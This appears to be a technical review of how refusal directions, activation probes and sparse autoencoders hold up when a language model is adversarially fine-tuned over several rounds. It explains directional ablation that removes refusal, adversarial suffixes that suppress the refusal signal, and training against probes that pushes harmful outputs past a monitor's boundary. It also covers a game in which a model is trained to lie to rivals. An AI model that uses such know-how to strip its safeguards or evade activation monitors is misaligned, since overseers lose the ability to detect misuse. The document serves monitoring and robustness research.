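# How Well Interpretability Findings Survive Repeated Adversarial Fine-Tuning

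## Interpretability findings and adversarial fine-tuning: the background

Interpretability research studies the numbers that a neural network computes between input and output, and tries to match parts of them to concepts people can name, such as a request being harmful or a statement being false. Each match is a finding about one particular set of weights, the parameters that training adjusts. After pretraining a language model on a very large body of text, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller, more specific data. They first train it to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and then often train it again to withstand people who try to get around the refusals. Each of these steps changes the weights, so it takes testing to find out whether an earlier finding still holds, and the answer may well differ between kinds of finding.

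Refusal is a convenient running example because it is easy to observe, many attacks target it, and researchers have an unusually clear finding about how models produce it.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to each vector. In simplified form, for token $i$ at layer $l$:

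$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one token at a time. The vector $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ is an activation in a running sum called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into probabilities for the next token.

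Later layers receive only the sum of earlier contributions. So when fine-tuning changes an early layer's weights, it can shift the input to everything downstream, including any tool a researcher has attached there.

### A direction for refusal

A direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept. The simplest recipe for one is to subtract two averages. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied it to chat models, meaning models after training to follow instructions and refuse (a base model has had pretraining only). They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded activations at the tokens right after the instruction, where the model has the whole request and has not yet begun to answer. Then they took the difference of the means:

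$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{i,\,\text{harmful}}^{(l)} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{i,\,\text{harmless}}^{(l)}$$

Each bar marks an average over the 128 instructions of that kind, at token position $i$ and layer $l$. The subtraction gives one candidate vector for every layer and token position. The refusal direction is selected from these as the candidate that, on separate validation prompts, best stopped refusal when removed and best caused refusal when added, with little other change in behaviour. Anyone who repeats the procedure on a later version of the model may therefore select a vector from another layer or position, and then has to decide whether it still counts as the same finding.

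Let $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ be the chosen vector scaled to length one. The number $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x}$ measures how far an activation extends along the direction. Directional ablation subtracts exactly that component:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x}$$

Afterwards $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x}' = 0$, and everything perpendicular to the direction is unchanged. Researchers use this to test whether a behaviour depends on the component. If removing the component makes the behaviour disappear, the behaviour depended on it.

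Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Ablating the component along $\mathbf{r}$ at every layer and position sharply reduced refusal rates, while adding $\mathbf{r}$ at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". They also used a second model to classify the answers for safety, because phrase matching doesn't show whether an answer is harmful.

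The result is strong evidence that the direction causally affects refusal, but weaker evidence about what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call the result an existence proof and leave that question open. Harmful prompts differ from harmless ones both in their content and in whether the model refuses them, so a difference of means between the two groups cannot separate a representation of harm from a representation of refusal. The method worked on 13 separately trained models, with a new direction computed for each. The experiment did not test whether one model's direction survives further training of that model.

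Adding a direction to activations in order to change what a model does goes by the name of steering. The direction need not come from a difference of means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of language models, one of which writes a description of an activation while the other rebuilds the activation from the description. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet that was heading for the rhyme "rabbit", edited the description so that it spoke of a mouse, and took the difference $\Delta$ between the two rebuilt activations. Then they steered:

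$$\mathbf{h} \rightarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the steering strength, and steering succeeded about half the time when $\alpha$ was large enough. Steering depends on both the direction and how later layers process it, and fine-tuning can change either. A direction might therefore lose its steering effect but still work well for reading activations.

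### Probes

Reading is the job of a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and outputs whether some property is present. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest is linear. For a prompt of $n$ tokens with activations $\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_n$ at one middle layer, the score is

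$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_j + b$$

Training chooses $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy between the human or synthetic label and the score, squashed to lie between 0 and 1. The trained probe flags a case when the squashed score passes a threshold. The AUC, a common measure of probe quality that does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

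The weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ is also a direction, but it supports weaker conclusions about the model than the refusal direction does. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, quite different vectors $\mathbf{w}$ can separate the classes about equally well, so a change in $\mathbf{w}$ after refitting is poor evidence that the model itself has changed.

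Probes can also fail when a model's weights haven't changed. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Any test of a probe on a fine-tuned model therefore has to hold the kind of input constant, or it can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of different inputs. Changing the batch size or numerical precision also slightly changes a model's activations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports tests of 768 probes across such settings. On the activations of a fixed prompt, the noise was small, had no systematic direction and did not make the probes less accurate. Rounding error is therefore unlikely to explain why a probe on prompt activations fails after fine-tuning.

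### Dictionaries of features

Directions and probes require someone to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, often many times larger than the number of dimensions. In its standard form the encoder computes how active each entry is:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

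ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{k} f_k(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_k$$

where $\mathbf{d}_k$, a column of the decoder matrix, is the direction of entry $k$. Each entry, with its direction and its level of activity, is a latent. The training loss trades accuracy against sparsity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1$$

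A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active at once. Constraining the length of the $\mathbf{d}_k$ prevents the network from reducing the last term just by shrinking the activities and growing the directions. Some variants drop that term and keep only the few largest latents. A person or another model then has to look at the text on which a latent is most active and guess what it stands for. In a chat model, one might hope to find one or a few latents that become active on requests the model is about to refuse.

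The usual reason for this extra work is superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so they must be separated before anyone can interpret them. This hypothesis is now disputed. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the classic examples in image models came from ordinary architectural faults and weak tools, and that most single neurons are legible as they stand. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select single neurons in open models. They found that steering with these neurons works about as well as steering with trained methods, though the neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers with labelled examples. Neurons are also convenient for studying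 stability, because neuron 512 of layer 20 keeps the same index after fine-tuning and can be compared directly with its earlier version, whereas two SAEs, one from before fine-tuning and one from after, list their latents in unrelated orders that must first be matched.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning is further training on inputs or internal disturbances chosen to make the model fail. As a formula it is a minimum over a maximum:

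$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x;\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

For refusal, $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is a refusal, and $\delta$ is a disturbance from some allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. The inner step searches for the disturbance that raises the loss most, given the current weights $\theta$. The outer step changes the weights so the model does better on that case. The search starts again after each update because the old disturbance may no longer work.

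Real training follows the formula only loosely. *SecPO* (2026), a study of defences against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model has to process), is an example. For each training case, the inner loop initialises ten adjustable vectors with the embeddings of common words like "the" and "of", then adjusts them for five or ten gradient steps to make the model more likely to obey the hidden instruction. The outer step uses direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. So the attacker and the defender optimise related but different quantities, and the attacker stops far from a true maximum. Even so, attacks on the trained model succeeded less often with ten inner steps than with five.

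The disturbance can enter the model at different depths. In text, it might be a string of odd-looking tokens after the request. This is the attack users can carry out, but *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the search over text as a hard combinatorial problem, because tokens are discrete and can't be moved slightly in a helpful direction. Embeddings are continuous and can be adjusted this way, though the result may not correspond to any text. Training on disturbed embeddings still helps considerably against text attacks and takes orders of magnitude less computation, according to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026). Latent adversarial training (LAT) goes deeper and applies the disturbance to activations, typically in the residual stream and with a cap on its size. The boundary between embeddings and activations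 is partly a matter of convention; *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) treats the embeddings as the network's first latent state.

There is some reason to expect adversarial fine-tuning to disturb the refusal direction in particular. On Qwen 1.8B Chat, Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions alone, with a random suffix, and with an adversarial suffix that defeats refusal. The activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction in the first two cases, but the adversarial suffix reduced this signal to about the level seen with harmless instructions. This result covers only one small model and one suffix. But if attacks commonly work by suppressing this component, then training against them directly affects what the direction measures. The model could end up with a more robust signal along the same direction, or with a refusal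 mechanism that relies on something else. Refusal feature adversarial training bases its attack on this kind of interpretability finding by ablating the refusal features during training.

### Rounds, frozen tools and refitted tools

A round consists of finding something in the model, training on the basis of it, and looking again. A single round may contain thousands of inner searches and weight updates, so it is much larger than one step of the min-max loop. Repeated adversarial fine-tuning means several rounds in a row, with weights $\theta_0, \theta_1, \theta_2$ and so on. Developers have a reason to run more rounds, because adversarial training mainly strengthens a model against the types of attack used in training, and attackers switch to other types.

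Suppose a researcher fits a probe on the activations of $\theta_0$, and training then produces $\theta_1$. There are two ways to look again. A frozen probe is the old one, with the same $\mathbf{w}$, $b$ and threshold, on the new model's activations. A refitted probe is one that the researcher trains again on those activations with the same labelled prompts. The distinction carries over to the other tools. One can ablate the old refusal direction in the new model, or compute a new difference of means and ablate that. (Papers on probes also speak of a "frozen language model", which only means that the model's weights stay fixed during the fitting of the probe.)

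The frozen and refitted probes test different things, so reporting only one result can mislead readers. Someone running a monitor needs the frozen probe to keep working. If a refitted probe succeeds, the property is still readable somewhere in the activations, but a monitor that uses the old probe may still fail. When only the frozen probe fails, the cause may be representational drift (a change in how the model encodes the property as its weights change) or just a shift of all scores past the old threshold. Adversarial training routinely regenerates its attacks after every weight update, but a probe stays the same unless someone refits it.

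### Why stability matters now

For years a stale probe mostly meant an outdated figure in a paper, but developers now run probes in production to monitor for misuse, as *Same Probe, Different Numbers* notes. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The team worries that reading outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models grow more capable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor.

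Google uses probes to detect misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini, drawing on work by Kramár and colleagues. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 that was nearly as robust to jailbreaks as separate classifier models, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. If fine-tuning slightly raised the scores of harmless conversations, false alarms could multiply at such a strict threshold. The AUC would barely change, because it measures only how well the probe ranks cases.

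The obvious remedy is to refit every tool after every training step, which is easy for some properties. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports that on Gemma-3-27B-IT, cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUC by a few hundredths for probes of high-stakes situations and harmful replies. For probes of whether the assistant had followed the user's instruction, AUC fell by as much as 0.21. Training a new SAE takes far more resources than refitting a probe, and the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues require training two further language models on the target model's activations. Developers will be tempted to reuse such tools on later versions of a model, which is safe only if the findings behind them still hold.

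## What a loop of interpreting, training and re-interpreting assumes

Anyone who reuses a finding on a later version of a model takes several things for granted. To see what they are, it helps to write the procedure out. Let $M_0$ be the model at the start and $M_1, M_2, \dots$ its versions after each round. With a direction as the finding, the loop runs like this:

1. Find a direction $\mathbf{r}_0$ in $M_0$ using labelled prompts, and check what it does.
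2. Train $M_0$ on an objective that may involve $\mathbf{r}_0$. The result is $M_1$.
3. Apply $\mathbf{r}_0$ to $M_1$ unchanged, or repeat the search on $M_1$ and get $\mathbf{r}_1$.
4. Treat $M_1$ as the new starting point and go back to step 1.

In step 3, applying the old direction is what Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, call anchored analysis, and searching again is comparative analysis.

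Some training methods already contain such a loop, and their developers have made opposite choices at step 3. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests while they ablate its refusal direction. They recompute the direction every four training steps, from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, because activations change during training. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, also ablate the direction during fine-tuning, but they use the original model's direction throughout. They had tried updating it and found the result "very unstable". They tested each direction by addition and ablation, as Arditi and colleagues do, and directions recomputed during training had trouble passing both tests.

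Yu and colleagues did not test their recomputed directions this way, so they could have missed the same instability. Both methods made models more robust, but that doesn't establish whether the vector they ablated late in training was still a refusal direction. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the loop by finding the next refusal direction, adding it to the set to ablate, and training the model to refuse again.

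### Six assumptions

A developer who goes round this loop assumes that:

1. the new model's activations still encode the property;
2. the old tool still reads it, with the old weights and threshold;
3. the direction still drives behaviour, so adding or ablating it does what it did before;
4. the labelled examples still mean the same to the new model, so that "harmful" and "harmless" prompts differ for it in the same respects;
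5. a second search finds the same thing, and not something else that passes the same test;
6. training did not reward defeating the tool.

These assumptions can fail separately. The first three are about the model, and tests for them appear below with the kinds of change. Labels and rewards need discussing first because they affect how to interpret any such test.

### Labels that stop separating the same things

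Refitting a probe keeps it up to date, but what it detects depends entirely on the labels. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same label, so a probe trained only on those trials could be reading either one. On rival trials the labels are opposites, so a probe that follows the prescribed answer will score below 0.5 as a detector of truth.

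Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game. At the last layer, the ally-only probe had an AUC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still decodable, and the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had learned to hide it. The second probe was trained on about twice as many examples, and because the prompt states the bit, it may just be detecting a retained copy.

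A second experiment is more troubling for the loop because it involved no model training. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen different system prompts, fitted a probe under one of them, and applied it unchanged under the other fourteen. This frozen probe's AUC on rival trials stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, while the AUCs of probes refitted under each prompt ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Under one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials, although both were perfect on held-out ally trials. So refitting a probe can make a model seem to have changed greatly when its weights are the same.

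The same thing could happen with refusal. $M_0$ refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and few others. Suppose adversarial training makes $M_1$ also refuse some prompts in the harmless set. The harmless mean now includes some refusals, so the new difference of means contains less of whatever encodes refusal, even if the representations of harmfulness and refusal haven't changed. A researcher can guard against this by including harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

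### Training that rewards defeating the tool

Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, which changes activations without regard to any particular probe, adversarial fine-tuning may target what an interpretability tool measures. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when a frozen probe is part of the training objective, harmful completions can move across the probe's fixed boundary while remaining separable from benign ones.

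Ablating a direction during training rewards the model for refusing without it. If the defence works as intended, the direction should lose some of its causal role, which would make the original finding less useful. Drift rates from ordinary fine-tuning, which lacks this incentive, may therefore be too low for this case.

### Kinds of change and how to detect them

"The representation drifted" can mean quite different things, and each common measure misses some of them.

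| Change from $M_0$ to $M_1$ | Measure that detects it | What can look unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Common shift: all activations move by the same vector | Recall at the old threshold | AUC; cosine between old and new difference of means |
| Rotation | Cosine between old and new directions; frozen-probe AUC | Refitted-probe AUC |
| General linear change, with stretching or shearing | Variance left unexplained by the best rotation but explained by the best linear map | Refitted-probe AUC |
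| The same latents fire on other inputs | Overlap of active latents on the same tokens | Cosine between whole activations |
| Erasure | Refitted-probe AUC near 0.5 | General language performance |
| Loss of causal role | Effect of adding or ablating the direction | Frozen- and refitted-probe AUC |

#### A common shift

The numbers in this first worked example, and in the two that follow, are illustrative. A probe computes the score $h_1 - 1$, where $h_1$ is one coordinate of the activation, and flags a prompt if the score is above zero. In $M_0$, all harmful prompts have $h_1 = 3$ and all harmless ones have $h_1 = -1$, so the scores are 2 and −2 and the probe makes no mistakes. Training then lowers $h_1$ by 2.5 for every prompt. Harmful prompts now have $h_1 = 0.5$ and score −0.5, so the probe misses all of them, while harmless prompts score −4.5. The probe's AUC is still 1 because every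 harmful prompt still scores higher than every harmless one, and the difference of means is also unchanged.

Recall at the old threshold, the share of harmful cases the probe catches, reveals the problem because it falls from 1 to 0. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is a different measure, for which a researcher resets the threshold on the new model until, say, 1% of harmless cases raise an alarm. That reset also removes any sign of a shift shared by harmful and harmless cases.

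A shift can also mislead causal tests. Directional ablation sets the component along the direction to zero. In the example, zero lies on the harmless side of the boundary in $M_0$, but in $M_1$ it is close to the harmful cases at 0.5. If the later layers of $M_1$ have adjusted to the shift, ablation would have little effect, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the direction had lost its causal role. Yu and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem. Harmless prompts need not sit near zero along the refusal direction, and in early tests the model's performance dropped considerably when they zeroed the component. For their attacks on finished models, they replaced it with its average value on harmless prompts. Measuring that average again in each model accounts for a shift.

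#### Rotation

For the second illustration, let the activations of each class form a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and put the two class means 3 units apart. The probe's weight vector points from one mean to the other. Training rotates the line between the means by an angle $t$. The frozen probe now sees only the part of the separation that lies along its old direction, which is $3\cos t$. The difference between the scores of a random harmful and a random harmless case has mean $3\cos t$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so

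$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3\cos t}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.98 at 0 degrees, 0.86 at 60 and 0.50 at 90. A refitted probe stays at 0.98 whatever the angle.

In the same example, a rotation of 60 degrees leaves the AUC at 0.86, but recall falls from 75% to 20% with the threshold set for 1% false positives. Real probes can also lose much more recall than AUC. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) applied frozen probes to updated versions of two open models. For harmfulness probes, the median AUC fell by 0.024, while the median recall at 1% false positives fell by 0.10. Duan also fitted new probes on a subset of the updated models, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, as we would expect if the property's representation had moved rather than disappeared.

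Cosine similarity between $\mathbf{r}_0$ and $\mathbf{r}_1$ measures rotation directly. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) re-estimate the direction at successive checkpoints and interpret an absolute cosine near 1 as little drift. But the absolute cosine would also be near 1 if the direction had reversed, and a frozen probe would then rank nearly every pair of cases the wrong way round. Sampling noise also makes two estimates from disjoint sets of prompts differ even when the model is the same, so the right baseline for any claim of drift is the cosine between two such estimates in $M_0$.

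#### A general linear change

Training doesn't have to preserve lengths and angles. Suppose a model computes its outputs as $U\mathbf{x}$ from a final activation $\mathbf{x}$. For any invertible matrix $A$, a model with activations $A\mathbf{x}$ and output matrix $UA^{-1}$ produces the same outputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) argues more generally that training on cross-entropy determines representations only up to an invertible linear map, so two models may differ by more than a rotation.

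This has an awkward consequence for tools. If $\mathbf{x}$ becomes $A\mathbf{x}$, a difference of means $\mathbf{r}$ becomes $A\mathbf{r}$. But the weight vector that gives the same probe scores as before is $A^{-\top}\mathbf{w}$, because

$$(A^{-\top}\mathbf{w})^\top A\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}$$

If $A$ is a rotation, $A^{-\top} = A$, so both vectors rotate in the same way. Stretching can change their directions differently, so the best direction for steering and the best one for reading may be the same in $M_0$ but differ in $M_1$.

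To see whether a rotation is enough, a researcher can run the same prompts through both models, giving pairs of activations $\mathbf{x}$ in $M_0$ and $\mathbf{y}$ in $M_1$. Then one fits a map between them and computes the unexplained share of the variance,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{y} - (A\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{y} - \bar{\mathbf{y}}\|^2}$$

first with $A$ restricted to rotations and then with any $A$. This needs no labels, but it does require keeping the old model or its stored activations.

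*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) compared such maps by how well they restored a failed tool. In small transformers trained on synthetic stories, tools matched to one checkpoint fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A linear map with an offset, fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs, restored them fully. A rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance, and recovering nearly all the rest required a non-orthogonal change of rank 16 to 64. These proportions come from three cases, only one of which compared checkpoints of the same model; the other two compared separately trained models. The results are some evidence that cosine similarity alone misses part of what happens during training, but little evidence of how large that part is in a big language model.

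#### The same latents on other inputs

SAE latents switch on and off at a threshold, so a small shift in the activations can change which latents are active. A natural measure is the overlap $|S_0 \cap S_1| / |S_0 \cup S_1|$, where $S_0$ and $S_1$ are the sets of latents that a frozen SAE activates on the same token in the two models.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) measures the cosine between latent activities before and after fine-tuning, and counts the latents that switch between active and inactive. When Gemma 3 1B was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests, the before-and-after cosine at layer 22 was 0.980 for whole activations but only 0.707 for latents. After training on a language-inference task, the figures were 0.960 and 0.557. Whole activations can look almost unchanged because components that barely move account for most of their length.

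Without a comparison to random perturbations of the same size, it isn't clear how much of the fall is due to fine-tuning in particular and how much to the sensitivity of thresholds. A latent that fires on different tokens may also still represent the same concept, and someone would have to examine the new tokens to find out.

#### Erasure

A frozen probe can't distinguish erased information from displaced information, so testing for erasure requires training a new probe. Dingeto produced both effects in the same kind of model. Continued training displaced the information, and a map restored it. Another objective, which pulled activations towards their own reconstruction from a text description, removed content at every strength tried, and freshly trained probes lost accuracy too. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, did not change, so ordinary performance tests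 would not have detected the loss.

A refitted linear probe's failure is evidence that the property was erased, but not proof. The property might survive at another layer or in a form that only a nonlinear probe can read, or the refitted probe might have had too few training examples to detect it.

#### Loss of causal role

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give an example of a property that can be decoded perfectly but has no effect on the model's answer. Let a label $Z$ be 0 or 1, and let a model give its two possible answers the scores 0 and $Z - 2$. The second score is always negative, so the model always picks the first answer, even though $Z$ can be recovered exactly from the scores. Any probe measure would give a perfect score here, and only an intervention could show whether a direction affects behaviour.

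Arditi and colleagues select a refusal direction using scores for ablation and addition. Computing the same scores for $\mathbf{r}_0$ in both $M_0$ and $M_1$ shows how the direction's effect on behaviour differs before and after training.

An intervention score can change for more than one reason. Ravulapalli and Chadha used steering to correct wrong answers in a task where a model must recall which job belongs to which name. Steering towards the job predicted by a probe corrected 56 of 298 errors at step 8,000 of Pythia-1.4B's pretraining, and 174 of 271 at step 143,000. Steering towards the correct job already corrected 239 of the 298 early errors, so the low early score was plausibly due to the choice of target rather than the model's response to steering. Anyone who tracks steering through rounds of training needs a similar comparison to distinguish a worse direction from a less responsive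 model.

Some evidence also suggests that later layers still respond to old representations. *Representational Inertia* (2026) describes replacing a fine-tuned model's activation at one layer with the one its earlier checkpoint computes on the same input. The remaining fine-tuned layers then behave like those of the base model, so a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gives safe advice again. An old direction may therefore still have an effect when a researcher adds it, even if the new model no longer produces it on its own. However, that experiment replaces whole activations, and a model trained to refuse under ablation might react differently.

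### Finding the same thing again

Suppose the search succeeds in $M_1$ and returns something that works. Whether it is the earlier finding is a further matter, and for dictionaries a good fit does not settle it. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, prove this for a simplified SAE without the ReLU, which describes activations with $k$ perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $W$. Replace $W$ by $WQ$, where $Q$ is any rotation within the $k$-dimensional space. The reconstruction depends only on

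$$WQ(WQ)^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

so it stays exactly the same, although every individual direction may have changed. A linear probe over all $k$ coordinates works as well as before. A concept that used to occupy one coordinate can now be spread over many.

They also looked for this effect in real models by training Pythia-160M for five rounds, each time on text the previous version had written, and comparing it with a copy trained on human text. Adapting the original SAE to each new version restored most of its reconstruction quality. Probes on all the latents did about as well as in the comparison model, but probes limited to the one or few most useful latents still did worse. In Gemma-2-2B, the adapted SAE showed no consistent loss of this kind, so the effect described in the proof is possible but not inevitable. Separately trained SAEs can differ even when the model stays the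 same, which makes matching latents across versions even harder.

Sets of refusal directions raise the same issue. Asif and Amiri summarise drift between two sets $B_0$ and $B_t$, each of $k$ perpendicular unit vectors, as

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\,\|B_0^\top B_t\|_*$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ adds up the singular values. The result is 0 whenever both sets span the same space, however much the individual vectors have turned within it. Asif and Amiri therefore also examine how harmful prompts are distributed over the separate directions. With $k = 1$ the formula reduces to one minus the absolute cosine, so it can't distinguish a direction from its reverse.

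### Small changes over many rounds

The third illustration combines several rounds, each of which rotates a direction by 20 degrees, so versions from consecutive rounds always have a cosine of 0.94. The final direction's angle from the original depends on how the rotations combine.

If each round turns the direction by 20° towards a new random one in a high-dimensional space, the new component is almost perpendicular to the original direction. Each round then multiplies the cosine between the current and original directions by about $\cos 20°$, so after $n$ rounds it is about $(\cos 20°)^n$. If every rotation is instead in the same plane and the same sense, the angles add and the cosine is $\cos(n \times 20°)$. The rotations might also cancel. The AUC figures below apply the formula from the second illustration to a frozen probe from $M_0$.

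| How the rotations combine | Cosine to start, 5 rounds | Cosine to start, 10 rounds | Frozen AUC, 5 rounds | Frozen AUC, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each round undoes the one before | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| A fresh random direction each round | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Same plane, same sense | −0.17 | −0.94 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

Per-round similarity is the same in all three rows, so it can't show whether a finding is stable over many rounds. Determining that requires comparing each version with $M_0$.

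Rounds of training on unrelated tasks might resemble the random case. Repeating one adversarial objective could push the model the same way each time, which would be closer to the bottom row. Both comparisons are conjecture, and real rotations may differ in size. Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction moved most in the first epoch of ordinary fine-tuning and more gradually afterwards. Long training on one objective may therefore do less damage than the table suggests, but introducing a new objective each round could cause another large early shift each time.

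For the simplified SAE, Gupte and colleagues relate the cost of an old dictionary directly to its total displacement. Let $S$ be the extra reconstruction error from keeping the $k$ directions of $M_0$ instead of using the best $k$ for the current model. Then

$$(\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1})\,\|\sin\Theta\|_F^2 \;\le\; S \;\le\; (\lambda_1 - \lambda_d)\,\|\sin\Theta\|_F^2$$

Here $\Theta$ contains the angles between the old and current $k$-dimensional spaces, and $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ are the variances of the current activations along their principal directions. The angles are measured between $M_0$ and the current model, so a series of small steps is harmless only if the steps don't accumulate.

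In these experiments, the frozen SAE for Pythia-160M got steadily worse over the five rounds relative to the comparison model. In Gemma-2-2B, the early layer hardly changed, but the damage at the late layer was large and kept growing. Each condition had only one series of models, and the training did the models considerable harm. By the fifth round, Pythia's perplexity on human text was 2.13 times that of the comparison model. Adversarial fine-tuning usually includes ordinary conversations to prevent this kind of decline, so it could cause slower drift, but it can also target the representation that the tool reads.

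## What adversarial training did to features in image classifiers

The oldest direct evidence on how adversarial training affects representations comes from image classifiers. In the 2010s researchers found that changing a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice could make a classifier mislabel the object in it. The most successful defence was the min-max training described above, where $\delta$ is a change to the pixels with length at most $\varepsilon$. Researchers still disagree about why the attacks work. Two explanations matter here because they lead to different expectations about which findings survive adversarial training.

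### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers learn any pattern that helps predict the label, and that attacks exploit the ones people can't see. They define a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. In this sense a feature is a pattern in the data and need not match any direction or latent in a model. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst change allowed by the set $\Delta$ to every image:

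$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this test.

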